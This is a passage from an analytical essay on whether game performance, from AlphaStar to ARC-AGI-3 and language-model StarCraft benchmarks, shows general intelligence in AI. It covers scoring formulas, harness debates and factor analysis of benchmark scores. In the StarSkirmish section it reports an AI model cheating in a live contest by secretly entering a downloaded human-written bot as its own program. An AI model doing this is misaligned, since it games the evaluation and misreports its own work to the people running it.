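All these correlations describe differences among people, who have the same kind of brain and only a few decades to use it. People who are quick at mental arithmetic also tend to be good at reasoning. A pocket calculator is quicker than any of them but can't reason. The correlation still holds among people, but the calculator does arithmetic differently, so we can't infer its other abilities from its speed.

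Intelligence test scores predicted skill at Space Fortress when everyone had a similar and fairly small amount of training. AlphaStar's agents each played for something like a thousand years, and nobody knows how closely intelligence would correlate with StarCraft skill among people with that much practice. The correlation might well be close to zero, since even slow learners would have had time to learn nearly everything they could.

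Research on far transfer further weakens the inference. We can infer some general ability from a person's skill at StarCraft because the person needed that ability to learn the game, not because playing developed it. AlphaStar's networks had no training before StarCraft. If learning StarCraft teaches people little beyond StarCraft, there is no obvious reason to think it taught AlphaStar more.

A varied set of games would be a better test for machines, as it is for people, but only if the same system plays all of them. In the studies by Quiroga and colleagues, each student played every game, whereas MuZero's 57 Atari scores came from 57 separately trained copies.

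## Tests on games the system has never seen

Researchers can test a machine as Quiroga and colleagues tested students, by giving it a varied set of unfamiliar games, allowing it little practice, and comparing it with people who are also new to the games. If the games really are unfamiliar, success is much stronger evidence of generality than a StarCraft rating, because developers can't train a program for a game they haven't seen.

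### General Game Playing and SIMA 2

Michael Genesereth and colleagues at Stanford started a contest of this kind, called General Game Playing, in 2005. They complained that the programmers of specialised systems such as Deep Blue had done most of the interesting analysis in advance. Programs in their contest received the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal logical language, had a few minutes to prepare, and then played without human help. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012. It played out many partly random games from its current position and chose the move that had led to the best results. This worked for many kinds of game, but only because the program was given the exact rules and could use them to simulate play. A person who picks up a new video game usually has to work out the rules by playing.

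DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, can play a game without being given the rules. It is built on the company's language model Gemini, gets information about the game only from the screen, and controls a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind trained it partly on recordings of people playing commercial 3D games, then tested it in games it had not trained on. These included the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft, where it completed more tasks than the first SIMA. It also explored worlds generated by Genie 3, another DeepMind model. In a new game it could improve without more human recordings, because Gemini generated tasks and scored its attempts.

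SIMA 2 is one agent that plays many games, so it comes closer to general ability than AlphaStar's separate networks did. But people told it what to do, so it did not have to discover the aim of the game. Minecraft is also one of the most written-about games, and Gemini had probably been trained on a great deal of text about it before SIMA 2 played it.

### AI GameStore

Ying and colleagues want to test machines on every game that people might make and enjoy, a space they call the "Multiverse of Human Games". They argue that people design games as miniatures of real activities and use them to prepare for life, so the full range of games covers nearly every skill people need. On this view, a machine that learned to play a fair sample of these games as well as a person with the same amount of practice would have human-like general intelligence.

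The argument is right about breadth, since games range from military planning to bluffing friends. But people keep the games they enjoy. Few would spend six months playing one about checking invoices, though many jobs require that sort of patience. A machine could also have strengths and weaknesses that no human designer thought to test.

To approximate the full space, the researchers started with 7,500 games from the Apple App Store and Steam, an online shop for computer games. They kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used a language model to select games that can be played in a few minutes, have a numerical score, and don't depend on special knowledge, as poker does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each of the 100 remaining games, which human testers helped to correct. This took about half an hour per game, so the researchers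 can keep adding new ones. They acknowledge that they have covered only casual digital games. StarCraft would probably not pass these filters, because a match can last an hour.

In the experiment, 106 people each played ten of the games once, for two minutes. Seven AI models had the same two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while the model chose its next actions. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people. The models did worst at games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaved.

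The 8.5% is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. The researchers set the human median at 100 and raised any score below 1 to 1. If a model scored 1 on 35% of the games and 25 on the rest, its ordinary average would be 16.6, but its geometric mean would be 25^0.65, or about 8.1. The actual results were similar. The models got almost nowhere on 30–40% of the games and scored 10% to 30% of the human median on most of the others, rather than about one-twelfth of it on every game.

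People may also have played the originals, which were popular games, whereas the models had at most been trained on text and pictures about them. In fast games, the models were also at a disadvantage because they had to choose a full second of actions without seeing their effects. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all date from 2025, and newer ones have since done far better at unfamiliar games of another kind.

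### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released a test that gives players much less information. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, and nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reproduces the instructions for language models, which begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest of the instructions only explain how to reply.

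Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use some combination of five keys, an undo command and clicks on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. The designers tried to rely only on knowledge that everyone has, such as that objects persist and collide, things fall, and some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

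They also tried to make each game new. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This applies the idea of complexity in Chollet's formula, since a short shared solution means that skill at one game supplies much of the skill at the other. They also required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they were more lenient about the first level, which serves as a tutorial.

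The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses 55 hidden games to test companies' models over the internet, and keeps another 55 for a competition in which programs run offline. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practice on the public games should be of limited help.

### How ARC-AGI-3 is scored

The score depends on how many moves a player needs the first time it meets a game. For one level, it is

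S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The cap prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The foundation's printed formula squares the cap too, which would allow 132%, but its explanation gives a maximum of 115%.)

Later levels count for more. If a game has n levels and the AI completes the first k of them, its score for the game is

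E = min(1 + 2 + … + k, 1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·S_k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The final score is the average of E over all the games. Suppose an AI playing a five-level game matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on levels 2 and 3, and gets stuck on level 4. It scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.75)/15, or 15%. An AI that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. One that beats the baseline on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth can't score more than 10/15, or 67%. Real games tend to be longer. *Schema* (2026), which describes a system that writes programs to model unknown environments, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven per game.

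A low score can therefore mean either that an AI failed or that it succeeded but took many actions. The foundation squared the ratio so that blindly trying everything would earn little credit. Thinking does not count as an action, however long or expensive it is.

### The human baseline

The foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level is the upper-median performance among the people who completed it, for example the third-best of five.

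The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people out of ten solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%.

The LessWrong user momom2 accused the foundation of choosing its measures to guarantee high human scores and very low AI ones. momom2 argued that squaring the ratio sharply lowers scores for below-human performance, while the cap removes credit for exceeding it, so the result is close to a yes-or-no answer to whether an AI matches the best humans. The baseline is actually a middling performance among people who succeeded, but the complaint about the headline comparison is fair because the baseline excludes those who gave up. However, the scoring does not explain why the first models did so badly. If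 the average tester scored 48% by the same formula, a model that scored below 1% was much worse than an ordinary person.

### From under 1% to nearly 100%

When the test was released in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among leading models, with 0.50%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, also stayed below 1%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the foundation studied 160 of their runs and blamed the low scores on recurring mistakes in reasoning. A specially trained program had won an early trial of the test in 2025 with 12.58%, but largely by learning which actions would change the picture and trying many of them.

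OpenAI had another explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% in July. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part. The same model had finished Pokémon FireRed and won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after its training data ended, though it may have known about the first Slay the Spire.

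OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record became too long, the other replaced it with a summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the amount of text it produced fell to a sixth. Neither setting contains any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT.

NVIDIA (2026) then reported scoring 100% on the public games with a system called AVO, built around Claude Opus 5. AVO adds lasting memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA had first used it to speed up programs for graphics chips, and adapted it to the games by changing its tools and how it judged results. NVIDIA compares the 100% with a baseline of 30% for the model alone, but 30% appears to be Opus 5's score on the hidden games, which are harder,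 so the comparison probably exaggerates AVO's effect. The foundation had warned that success on the public games is not a valid measure of progress, and had released software that scores 100% on them just by replaying human moves.

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which did almost as well on games that outsiders could not see. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the provider's adapter, which preserves its reasoning and summarises long records. It used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track play.

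Other companies' models followed. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores for 2026, without stating the harness for each:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
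| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's previous test, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 84%. The two models were nearly equal on these static puzzles but 70 points apart on the games, though a difference in harness may account for some of the gap. Solving a puzzle when all the evidence is given does not guarantee that a model can find the evidence for itself.

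Open models running offline have also improved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the research company Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system, which reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using a single graphics card for nine hours. The system tries a few actions at a time to test ideas about the rules, then records in files what it has confirmed and ruled out. No company could have seen the competition's games by testing a model over the internet, so these results make it less likely that high scores depend on leaked games. But the competitors built their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, and much of the intelligence in those systems may come from the people who built them.

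### Whether the harness is part of the system

The difference between Astra's two scores started an argument about what had earned the higher one. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, takes the side that the title states. Faisal reports a similar gap for two other models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
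| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

The gap is large, but Constantin's title goes too far. In OpenAI's July experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol also had its reasoning preserved and its records summarised, but it scored only 38.3%, even though the games were easier. With the standard harness, OpenAI's best score on the hidden games rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the model. The adapter let Astra use an ability that GPT-5.6 Sol had to a much smaller degree.

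In March the foundation argued against harnesses, saying that a future AGI would not need task-specific outside help. It had good evidence that such help can mislead. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had effectively put part of the solution to the first game into the harness, and this did not help with the second.

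That objection doesn't apply to the adapter, which contains no strategy for any game. A person who plays a new game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and nobody regards this as outside help. Making a model rely on its notes is more like testing someone with severe amnesia, so it isn't fair to compare the result with those of testers whose memories work normally. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and the 62.7% shows that Astra could learn a good deal even without the adapter.

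The harness should therefore count as part of the system if the system keeps it from task to task, but not if an engineer writes it for the test. By this standard, the 99.9% counts as Astra's own result. NVIDIA's system is harder to classify because its general parts came from other work, but its engineers connected it to games that anyone could study beforehand.

### What the high scores are evidence of

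Astra's result is far better evidence of general ability than AlphaStar's rating. The same model played all 55 games and had to discover the rules and aim of each. It did this in fewer moves than most people, whereas AlphaStar's agents needed hundreds of times more practice than a professional. For short games like these, Astra meets the standard of skill-acquisition efficiency that Chollet proposed in 2019, at least if efficiency is measured in moves.

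Astra is much less efficient than the human testers when efficiency is measured in money. Its 99.9% score cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, while the testers, who got through about nine games per session, cost at most about $20 per game. Cost doesn't determine whether a system is intelligent, but the efficiency comparison depends heavily on whether the cost of thinking is counted. Astra can consider far more possibilities between moves than a person would in a session of a few minutes.

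A more serious doubt is how unfamiliar the games were. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, making it good at games of this kind without showing it any of the hidden ones. The foundation thinks something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier tests. In one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to the colours that the puzzles use for the numbers 3 and 6, although its instructions did not mention the colours or the name of the test. Companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't rule out that the same thing happened with ARC-AGI-3.

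Training on similar games would weaken the evidence without removing it. The model would still have to work out each new game from a few dozen moves. KataGo, by contrast, could not adapt to an unfamiliar ring of stones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports improvement outside games, with a score of 98% on a very difficult set of mathematics problems and higher scores at operating a computer. Training narrowly for ARC-AGI-3 would probably not produce these gains, though OpenAI could have trained for each of them separately.

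### Whether the result should have changed the designers' minds

Before Astra, the ARC Prize foundation treated AI's failure on its tests as proof that AGI had not arrived. On its page announcing ARC-AGI-3, it wrote that "we do not have AGI" as long as the gap between humans and AI remained. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which it published in April 2026 with data from 458 testers, repeated that there was no AGI yet and called the data "the receipt". Five months later, Astra had surpassed the human baseline on this test. The foundation acknowledged this but kept looking for abilities that AI still lacks.

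This is less inconsistent than it looks, because *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025), a forum post about a talk by Chollet, had already noted that high scores on these tests would not show that a system is AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims made for neural networks, also considers success impressive but not proof that a system is AGI. An AGI should also be able to learn a job over several months or look after a child, whereas these games take people about eight minutes.

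Failing can also be much stronger evidence than passing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AGI would pass 95% of the time and a system short of AGI 20% of the time. A failure is then 16 times as likely from a system short of AGI as from an AGI, while a pass is only 4.75 times as likely from an AGI. A pass would raise a 10% probability of AGI to about 35%, or to only about 15% if training on similar games gave systems short of AGI a 60% chance of passing. The probability rises in both cases, so anyone who counted failures as evidence against AGI has to count a pass as at least some evidence for it.

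The result should have changed the designers' minds more on a narrower question. In March they wrote that AI reasoning works only in fields where the model already has enough knowledge and gets exact feedback on its answers, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. They built the games so that prior knowledge would help little, and the only feedback on success was reaching the next level. Unless Astra had trained on close copies, its success is strong evidence that this limit was much weaker by September than they had believed. It is also strong evidence for the progress claim, since a test that its designers considered the only unsolved one of its kind lasted less than six months.

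The foundation seems to have changed its view of what AI lacks. Faisal reports that it sees the same abilities (finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring) behind ARC-AGI-3 scores and the year's AI-assisted mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It now speaks of an "invention gap", meaning that AI can work through a precisely stated problem but is less able to come up with new ideas. It plans to test this with ARC-AGI-4, which it intends to release in early 2027.

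Replacing a test that AI has passed doesn't necessarily move the goalposts. The foundation had said in March that the gap it measures would keep moving and require new versions. Chollet had also given a criterion for stopping. In December 2024, after an OpenAI model did well on the first ARC test, he said AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-4 will fit that criterion only if ordinary people find it easy. If most people can't produce the new ideas it requires, an AI's failure will be little evidence that the AI lacks an ordinary person's general intelligence.

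## Language models at StarCraft, and whether game scores track other abilities

GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people, but it plays StarCraft like a beginner. AlphaStar played StarCraft superbly but could do nothing else. These examples suggest that a StarCraft rating may be a poor guide to what else a machine can do.

### Matches between language models

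In September 2026 Ben Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* reported 171 matches between language models at StarCraft: Brood War, the 1998 expansion of the original game. There were nineteen entrants, and each played all the others once. They were nine models, several of which entered at more than one reasoning setting, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. These were the top nine entrants:

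| Model and reasoning setting | Wins–losses | Actions per minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Claude Fable | 15–3 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12–6 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12–6 | 10.5 | $20.78 |
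| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 9–9 | 23.8 | $0.42 |

Astra's perfect record does not show how well it plays StarCraft, because it played only other models. Swerdlow judged that none of the models played above beginner level. Even the best could not build a complex army or fend off a simple attack. He thought a human beginner who rushed to build cannons at the start would have won every game.

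Other contests between models also rank them without measuring how well any of them plays. To find that out, we would need human opponents or programs of known strength. In LLM Skirmish, a February 2026 benchmark where models write code to play a strategy game, Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of its 100 games against other models. In the first chess tournament at Kaggle's Game Arena, in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against Grok 4.

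### Whether slow responses explain the poor play

At its best setting, Astra gave about 12 orders a minute. Human players usually take 30 to 300 actions a minute, so one explanation is that the models choose suitable actions but can't carry them out in time.

There is good evidence that slowness hurts language models at StarCraft. Swerdlow saw older models treat the game as if the players took turns, and lose their bases while they were thinking. OpenAI's models often sent a single worker across the map to attack the enemy's workers, which worked "shockingly well" because the other model would spend dozens of seconds deciding how to respond. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from other two-player contests, where models that reason at length did best when the players took turns but often lost in real time because they responded too late.

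Astra also does much better at games that stop while it thinks. In September 2026 a developer had it play through Portal, a 3D puzzle game. KOCPC, a technology news site, reported that it finished in 23 hours and 43 minutes, with the game paused whenever it was thinking. According to OODA Loop's brief on the same run, Astra made 3,336 calls to the software that controlled the game, or about one every 26 seconds. At that rate, a StarCraft player would lose to almost anyone. Pokémon, which GPT-5.6 Sol has also finished, similarly lets the player take time to think. Even there the models are inefficient. Claude Opus 5 took about four times as many frames as the human record to win the first badge in Pokémon Blue.

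But slowness doesn't explain which models won. GPT-5.6 Luna gave nearly twice as many orders as Astra at its highest setting, but won half as many games. Astra did best when it thought longest and acted least, though a difference of four wins in 18 games could easily be luck, and Sol's results don't show the same pattern. All the entrants were so slow by human standards that these comparisons can't show how well Astra would play at 200 actions a minute.

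Some mistakes also had little to do with speed. OpenAI's models often split into separate agents for running the economy, producing units and commanding the army. These agents hardly communicated, so the commander sent each new unit into battle alone while the others were planning a bigger army. When Swerdlow helped direct the models, they timed their attacks much better. They were evidently fast enough to carry out a coordinated plan, but on their own they didn't come up with one or keep to it.

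The clearest case is a match in which xAI's Grok 4.6 gave only six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never produced a combat unit. In that time it wrote 11,138 tokens (words and word fragments) of reasoning, which would take less than four minutes at 50 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a language model. Grok therefore had enough time to think but, as Swerdlow puts it, failed to keep observing and acting.

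Rerunning the same matches with the game paused while the models think would distinguish between the two explanations. If Astra then played well, slow responses would be most of the problem. Having the models write a program in advance and letting it play would also remove response time from the comparison.

### Models that write StarCraft programs

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, which McPheeters published in October 2026, gives each model one hour to write a C++ program that plays Brood War as Protoss. The model starts with a program that only mines minerals, the source code of three simple demonstration players, and two standard tools, one for simulating fights and one for analysing maps. During the hour it can play practice games and read reports on them. Nine models each did this five times, and each finished program played 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents.

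GPT-6 Astra came first again. But against the three strongest human-written programs, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, it won only 7% of its games, or about 19 out of 270. Slow responses can't explain these losses, since a compiled program reacts as fast as its opponents do.

However, the models had only an hour. Human programmers develop programs like Stardust over months or years, and few could write a competitive one in an hour. McPheeters expects models to do better with more time, but points out that the test is easier than a real tournament because it uses only three small maps. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can't yet match expert work in an hour, but we can't infer much from it about how well they understand StarCraft.

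The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents during the hour. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing these opponents early, while they were still losing to them, whereas the weakest models rarely or never played them. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker programs. Results from nine models aren't enough to establish that practising against strong opponents caused the better scores, since a stronger model may both write better code and choose better opponents.

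Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) reports that in a related live contest on 2 October, Astra downloaded Stardust and entered it in place of its own program, until McPheeters noticed and restored the old code. If he hadn't, Astra's win rate would have measured the skill of Stardust's human author. The benchmark itself ran without internet access, so its scores don't have this problem.

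### Proofs and beginner mistakes

The same generation of models has done important work in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol, which lost at least five of its 18 StarCraft matches at every listed setting, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open since the 1970s. The conjecture states that if no single link in a network is the only connection between two parts, there is a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. OpenAI reports that Astra has also helped to solve long-standing problems.

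A mathematician can discard failed attempts and publish the one that works, but a StarCraft player has to act sensibly throughout the game, with partial information, and can't undo the loss of an army. Companies have also trained their models heavily on mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers. They could do the same with StarCraft, and McPheeters and the company Good Start Labs already offer StarSkirmish as a training environment. If developers use it, scores will probably rise quickly, but they will then be weaker evidence of general ability.

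Playing worse than a human beginner is stronger evidence of a weakness than losing to Stardust, which would beat most people too. Ordinary people learn within a few evenings to gather an army before attacking, and the models had presumably read that advice many times. The contrast with mathematics therefore suggests a real gap in their ability to keep several activities going at once while the situation changes. Everything else they can do is still evidence of breadth.

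### How factor analysis of AI models works

One model that excels at proofs but plays StarCraft poorly doesn't show whether the two abilities are correlated across models. To find out, researchers have applied factor analysis, which psychologists use to study g, to models' scores on benchmarks (standard AI tests).

They start with a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests marked in different units count equally, and calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. Then they find the weighted total of the columns that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The variance of this total is called its eigenvalue. Dividing the eigenvalue by the number of benchmarks gives the share of the variation in scores that the total accounts for.

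The share would be about 1/12, or 8%, if twelve benchmarks were unrelated, and 100% if all twelve ranked and spaced the models identically. *AI Cartography* (2026) says many leaderboards present abilities as unrelated, and calls this picture naive.

Even random data produce some eigenvalues larger than others, so researchers generate random tables of the same size and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than nearly all the corresponding random ones. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this for 96 configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on twelve benchmarks in July 2026. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the random threshold of 1.79, and accounted for 79.4% of the variance (9.53/12). The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so by this rule the twelve benchmarks measure one thing.

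### Evidence for a common factor

Zhu's result fits a series of earlier ones. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, downloaded scores for 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies, leaving 591. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a more recent set of 156 models, and Krakauer used a small set of 19 major releases.

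| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

For comparison, Ilić and Gignac put the figure for people at 40% to 50%. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found the same pattern in Danish, with one component explaining 75% of the variation across eight tests.

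An early study, *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), found less unity among abilities than later studies did. Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that the largest factor explained 33% of the variation that the tasks shared and correlated at 0.51 with reasoning. The three factors were therefore distinct but far from independent. The difference from later studies is partly due to method, because the number of factors depends on the rule for deciding which to keep.

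The research group Epoch AI gives each model a single number, its capabilities index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Models that took different tests can then be compared, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. But the method assumes that one dimension is enough to describe the models' abilities, so the index is not independent evidence that there is only one.

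A better test is whether the factor predicts results that didn't go into it. Zhu took four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of software, and predicted each from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and a prediction from three factors explained 81%. So a model's average is a very good guide to its score on another test of this kind, though it doesn't capture everything. None of the twelve benchmarks was a game.

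### What nine models can establish

McPheeters ranked the nine models by StarSkirmish score and by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The rank correlation was only 0.26. Astra came first at StarSkirmish but tied for fourth on the index.

For nine models without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 120

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. It is 1 when the two lists agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. With so few models, one of them can change it dramatically. If two lists agreed perfectly except that the last model on one came first on the other, d would be 8 for that model and 1 for each of the rest. The sum would be 64 + 8, or 72, and ρ would fall from 1 to 0.4.

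The usual approximation gives McPheeters's correlation of 0.26 a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be as strong as any in the studies above, or negative. If the correlation stayed at 0.26, it would take nearly 60 models to rule out zero. The ranks are also uncertain, since the models in third, fourth and fifth place scored within two points of one another, while the best and worst of Gemini 4 Argon's five programs were 18 points apart.

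StarSkirmish scores agreed better with scores on Vals IOI, which uses olympiad programming problems in C++, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. McPheeters suggests that developers have tuned their models for the most popular benchmarks, while scores on less familiar tests of difficult programming still correlate with each other. This is plausible, but only seven of the nine models had WeirdML scores, and a game compared with several benchmarks will match some better than others by chance.

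Results from the first version of the test are a reason not to read much into such correlations. In *StarSkirmish Bench* (2026), which covered ten models in September, McPheeters found strong correlations between the models' scores and their results on four programming benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench. Three weeks later, the strong correlation with Terminal-Bench had disappeared. The harness, the reasoning settings, the scoring and some of the models had changed by then, so nobody can tell whether tuning, the new conditions or luck was responsible.

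StarSkirmish also measures how well a model writes a program to play StarCraft, rather than how well the model itself plays. If its scores match those on other C++ problems, that may reflect skill at C++ rather than strategy. *Brood War Bench* tests play directly, and its ranking looks roughly like one by general ability, with Astra and Fable at the top and smaller or older models below them. But it also covers only nine models, and results from several settings of the same model aren't separate evidence.

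### One ability, shared data or scale

Even a strong common factor could have several causes. One is that models get bigger and better over time. Old, small models do worse at everything than new, large ones, so any two benchmarks will correlate across a group that includes both. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor.

Statisticians can remove this effect by comparing each model's scores with those expected for its release date. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 and each correlates with release date at 0.7. The remaining correlation is (0.8 − 0.7²)/(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.61. Progress over time would explain some of the original correlation but not most of it.

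The real figures look similar. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with only 96 configurations the true drop could be anywhere from 0 to 33 points. Zhu reports that when Kearns adjusted for model size instead, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the common factor therefore remains after each correction.

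These corrections may also remove too much. Larger and newer models could do better at everything because they have more general ability, in which case scale would be the cause of that ability rather than a competing explanation for the scores. Zhu warns that the part associated with date includes real progress.

Training data could produce a common factor without any general skill. Large libraries have more books on both botany and law than small ones, so the sizes of the two collections correlate across libraries, even though learning botany doesn't help anyone understand law. Likewise, a model that learned from more text will know more about most subjects. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. Nearly all of the tests are written questions or programming tasks, and this similarity adds to the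 doubt.

If the common factor mostly reflects how much knowledge a model has stored, it should predict scores well on subjects that the training data cover well, and much less well on tasks that depend on practice. This would explain why models that can prove famous conjectures play StarCraft at a beginner's level. But it would not explain Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 unless Astra had trained on very similar games, so stored knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

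After removing the common factor, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations between his five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities underneath the general one, but the average is not evidence of that. All five benchmarks had nearly the same weight in the common factor, so removing it leaves scores that measure how far a model was above or below its own average on each test. A model can't be above its own average on every test, and if five such scores have equal variance, their average correlation must be −1/4, almost exactly what Krakauer found.

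Scores remained positively correlated between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59), and between school arithmetic and short programming problems (0.53). Krakauer also found that the first component explained less of the variation over time. It explained 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, when companies improved their models mainly by making them bigger, then 80% over the next six months and 64% from late 2024 onwards. That would fit the view that models are specialising, but the last group contained only four models.

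To find out whether skill at games belongs to the common factor, researchers would have to test several dozen models on both the usual benchmarks and a varied set of games, as Quiroga and colleagues did with students. They would also have to compare models of similar age and size, and use games that the developers had not trained for. A strong correlation would then justify inferring something about a language model's other abilities from its play, but the inference would not extend to AlphaStar, which learned in a different way and could not attempt any of the other tests.

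## Moravec's paradox and the choice of tasks that test intelligence

Language models have proved a famous conjecture but have not managed to gather an army before attacking, which most people would find easier. Roboticists saw a more extreme mismatch decades ago, when computers could solve calculus problems but could barely pick up a toy block. People call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

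Researchers chose StarCraft, like chess and Go before it, partly because it is hard for people. If what people find hard is a poor guide to what is hard for machines, even the game people find hardest may be a poor test of a machine's intelligence.

### Toy blocks and drink cans

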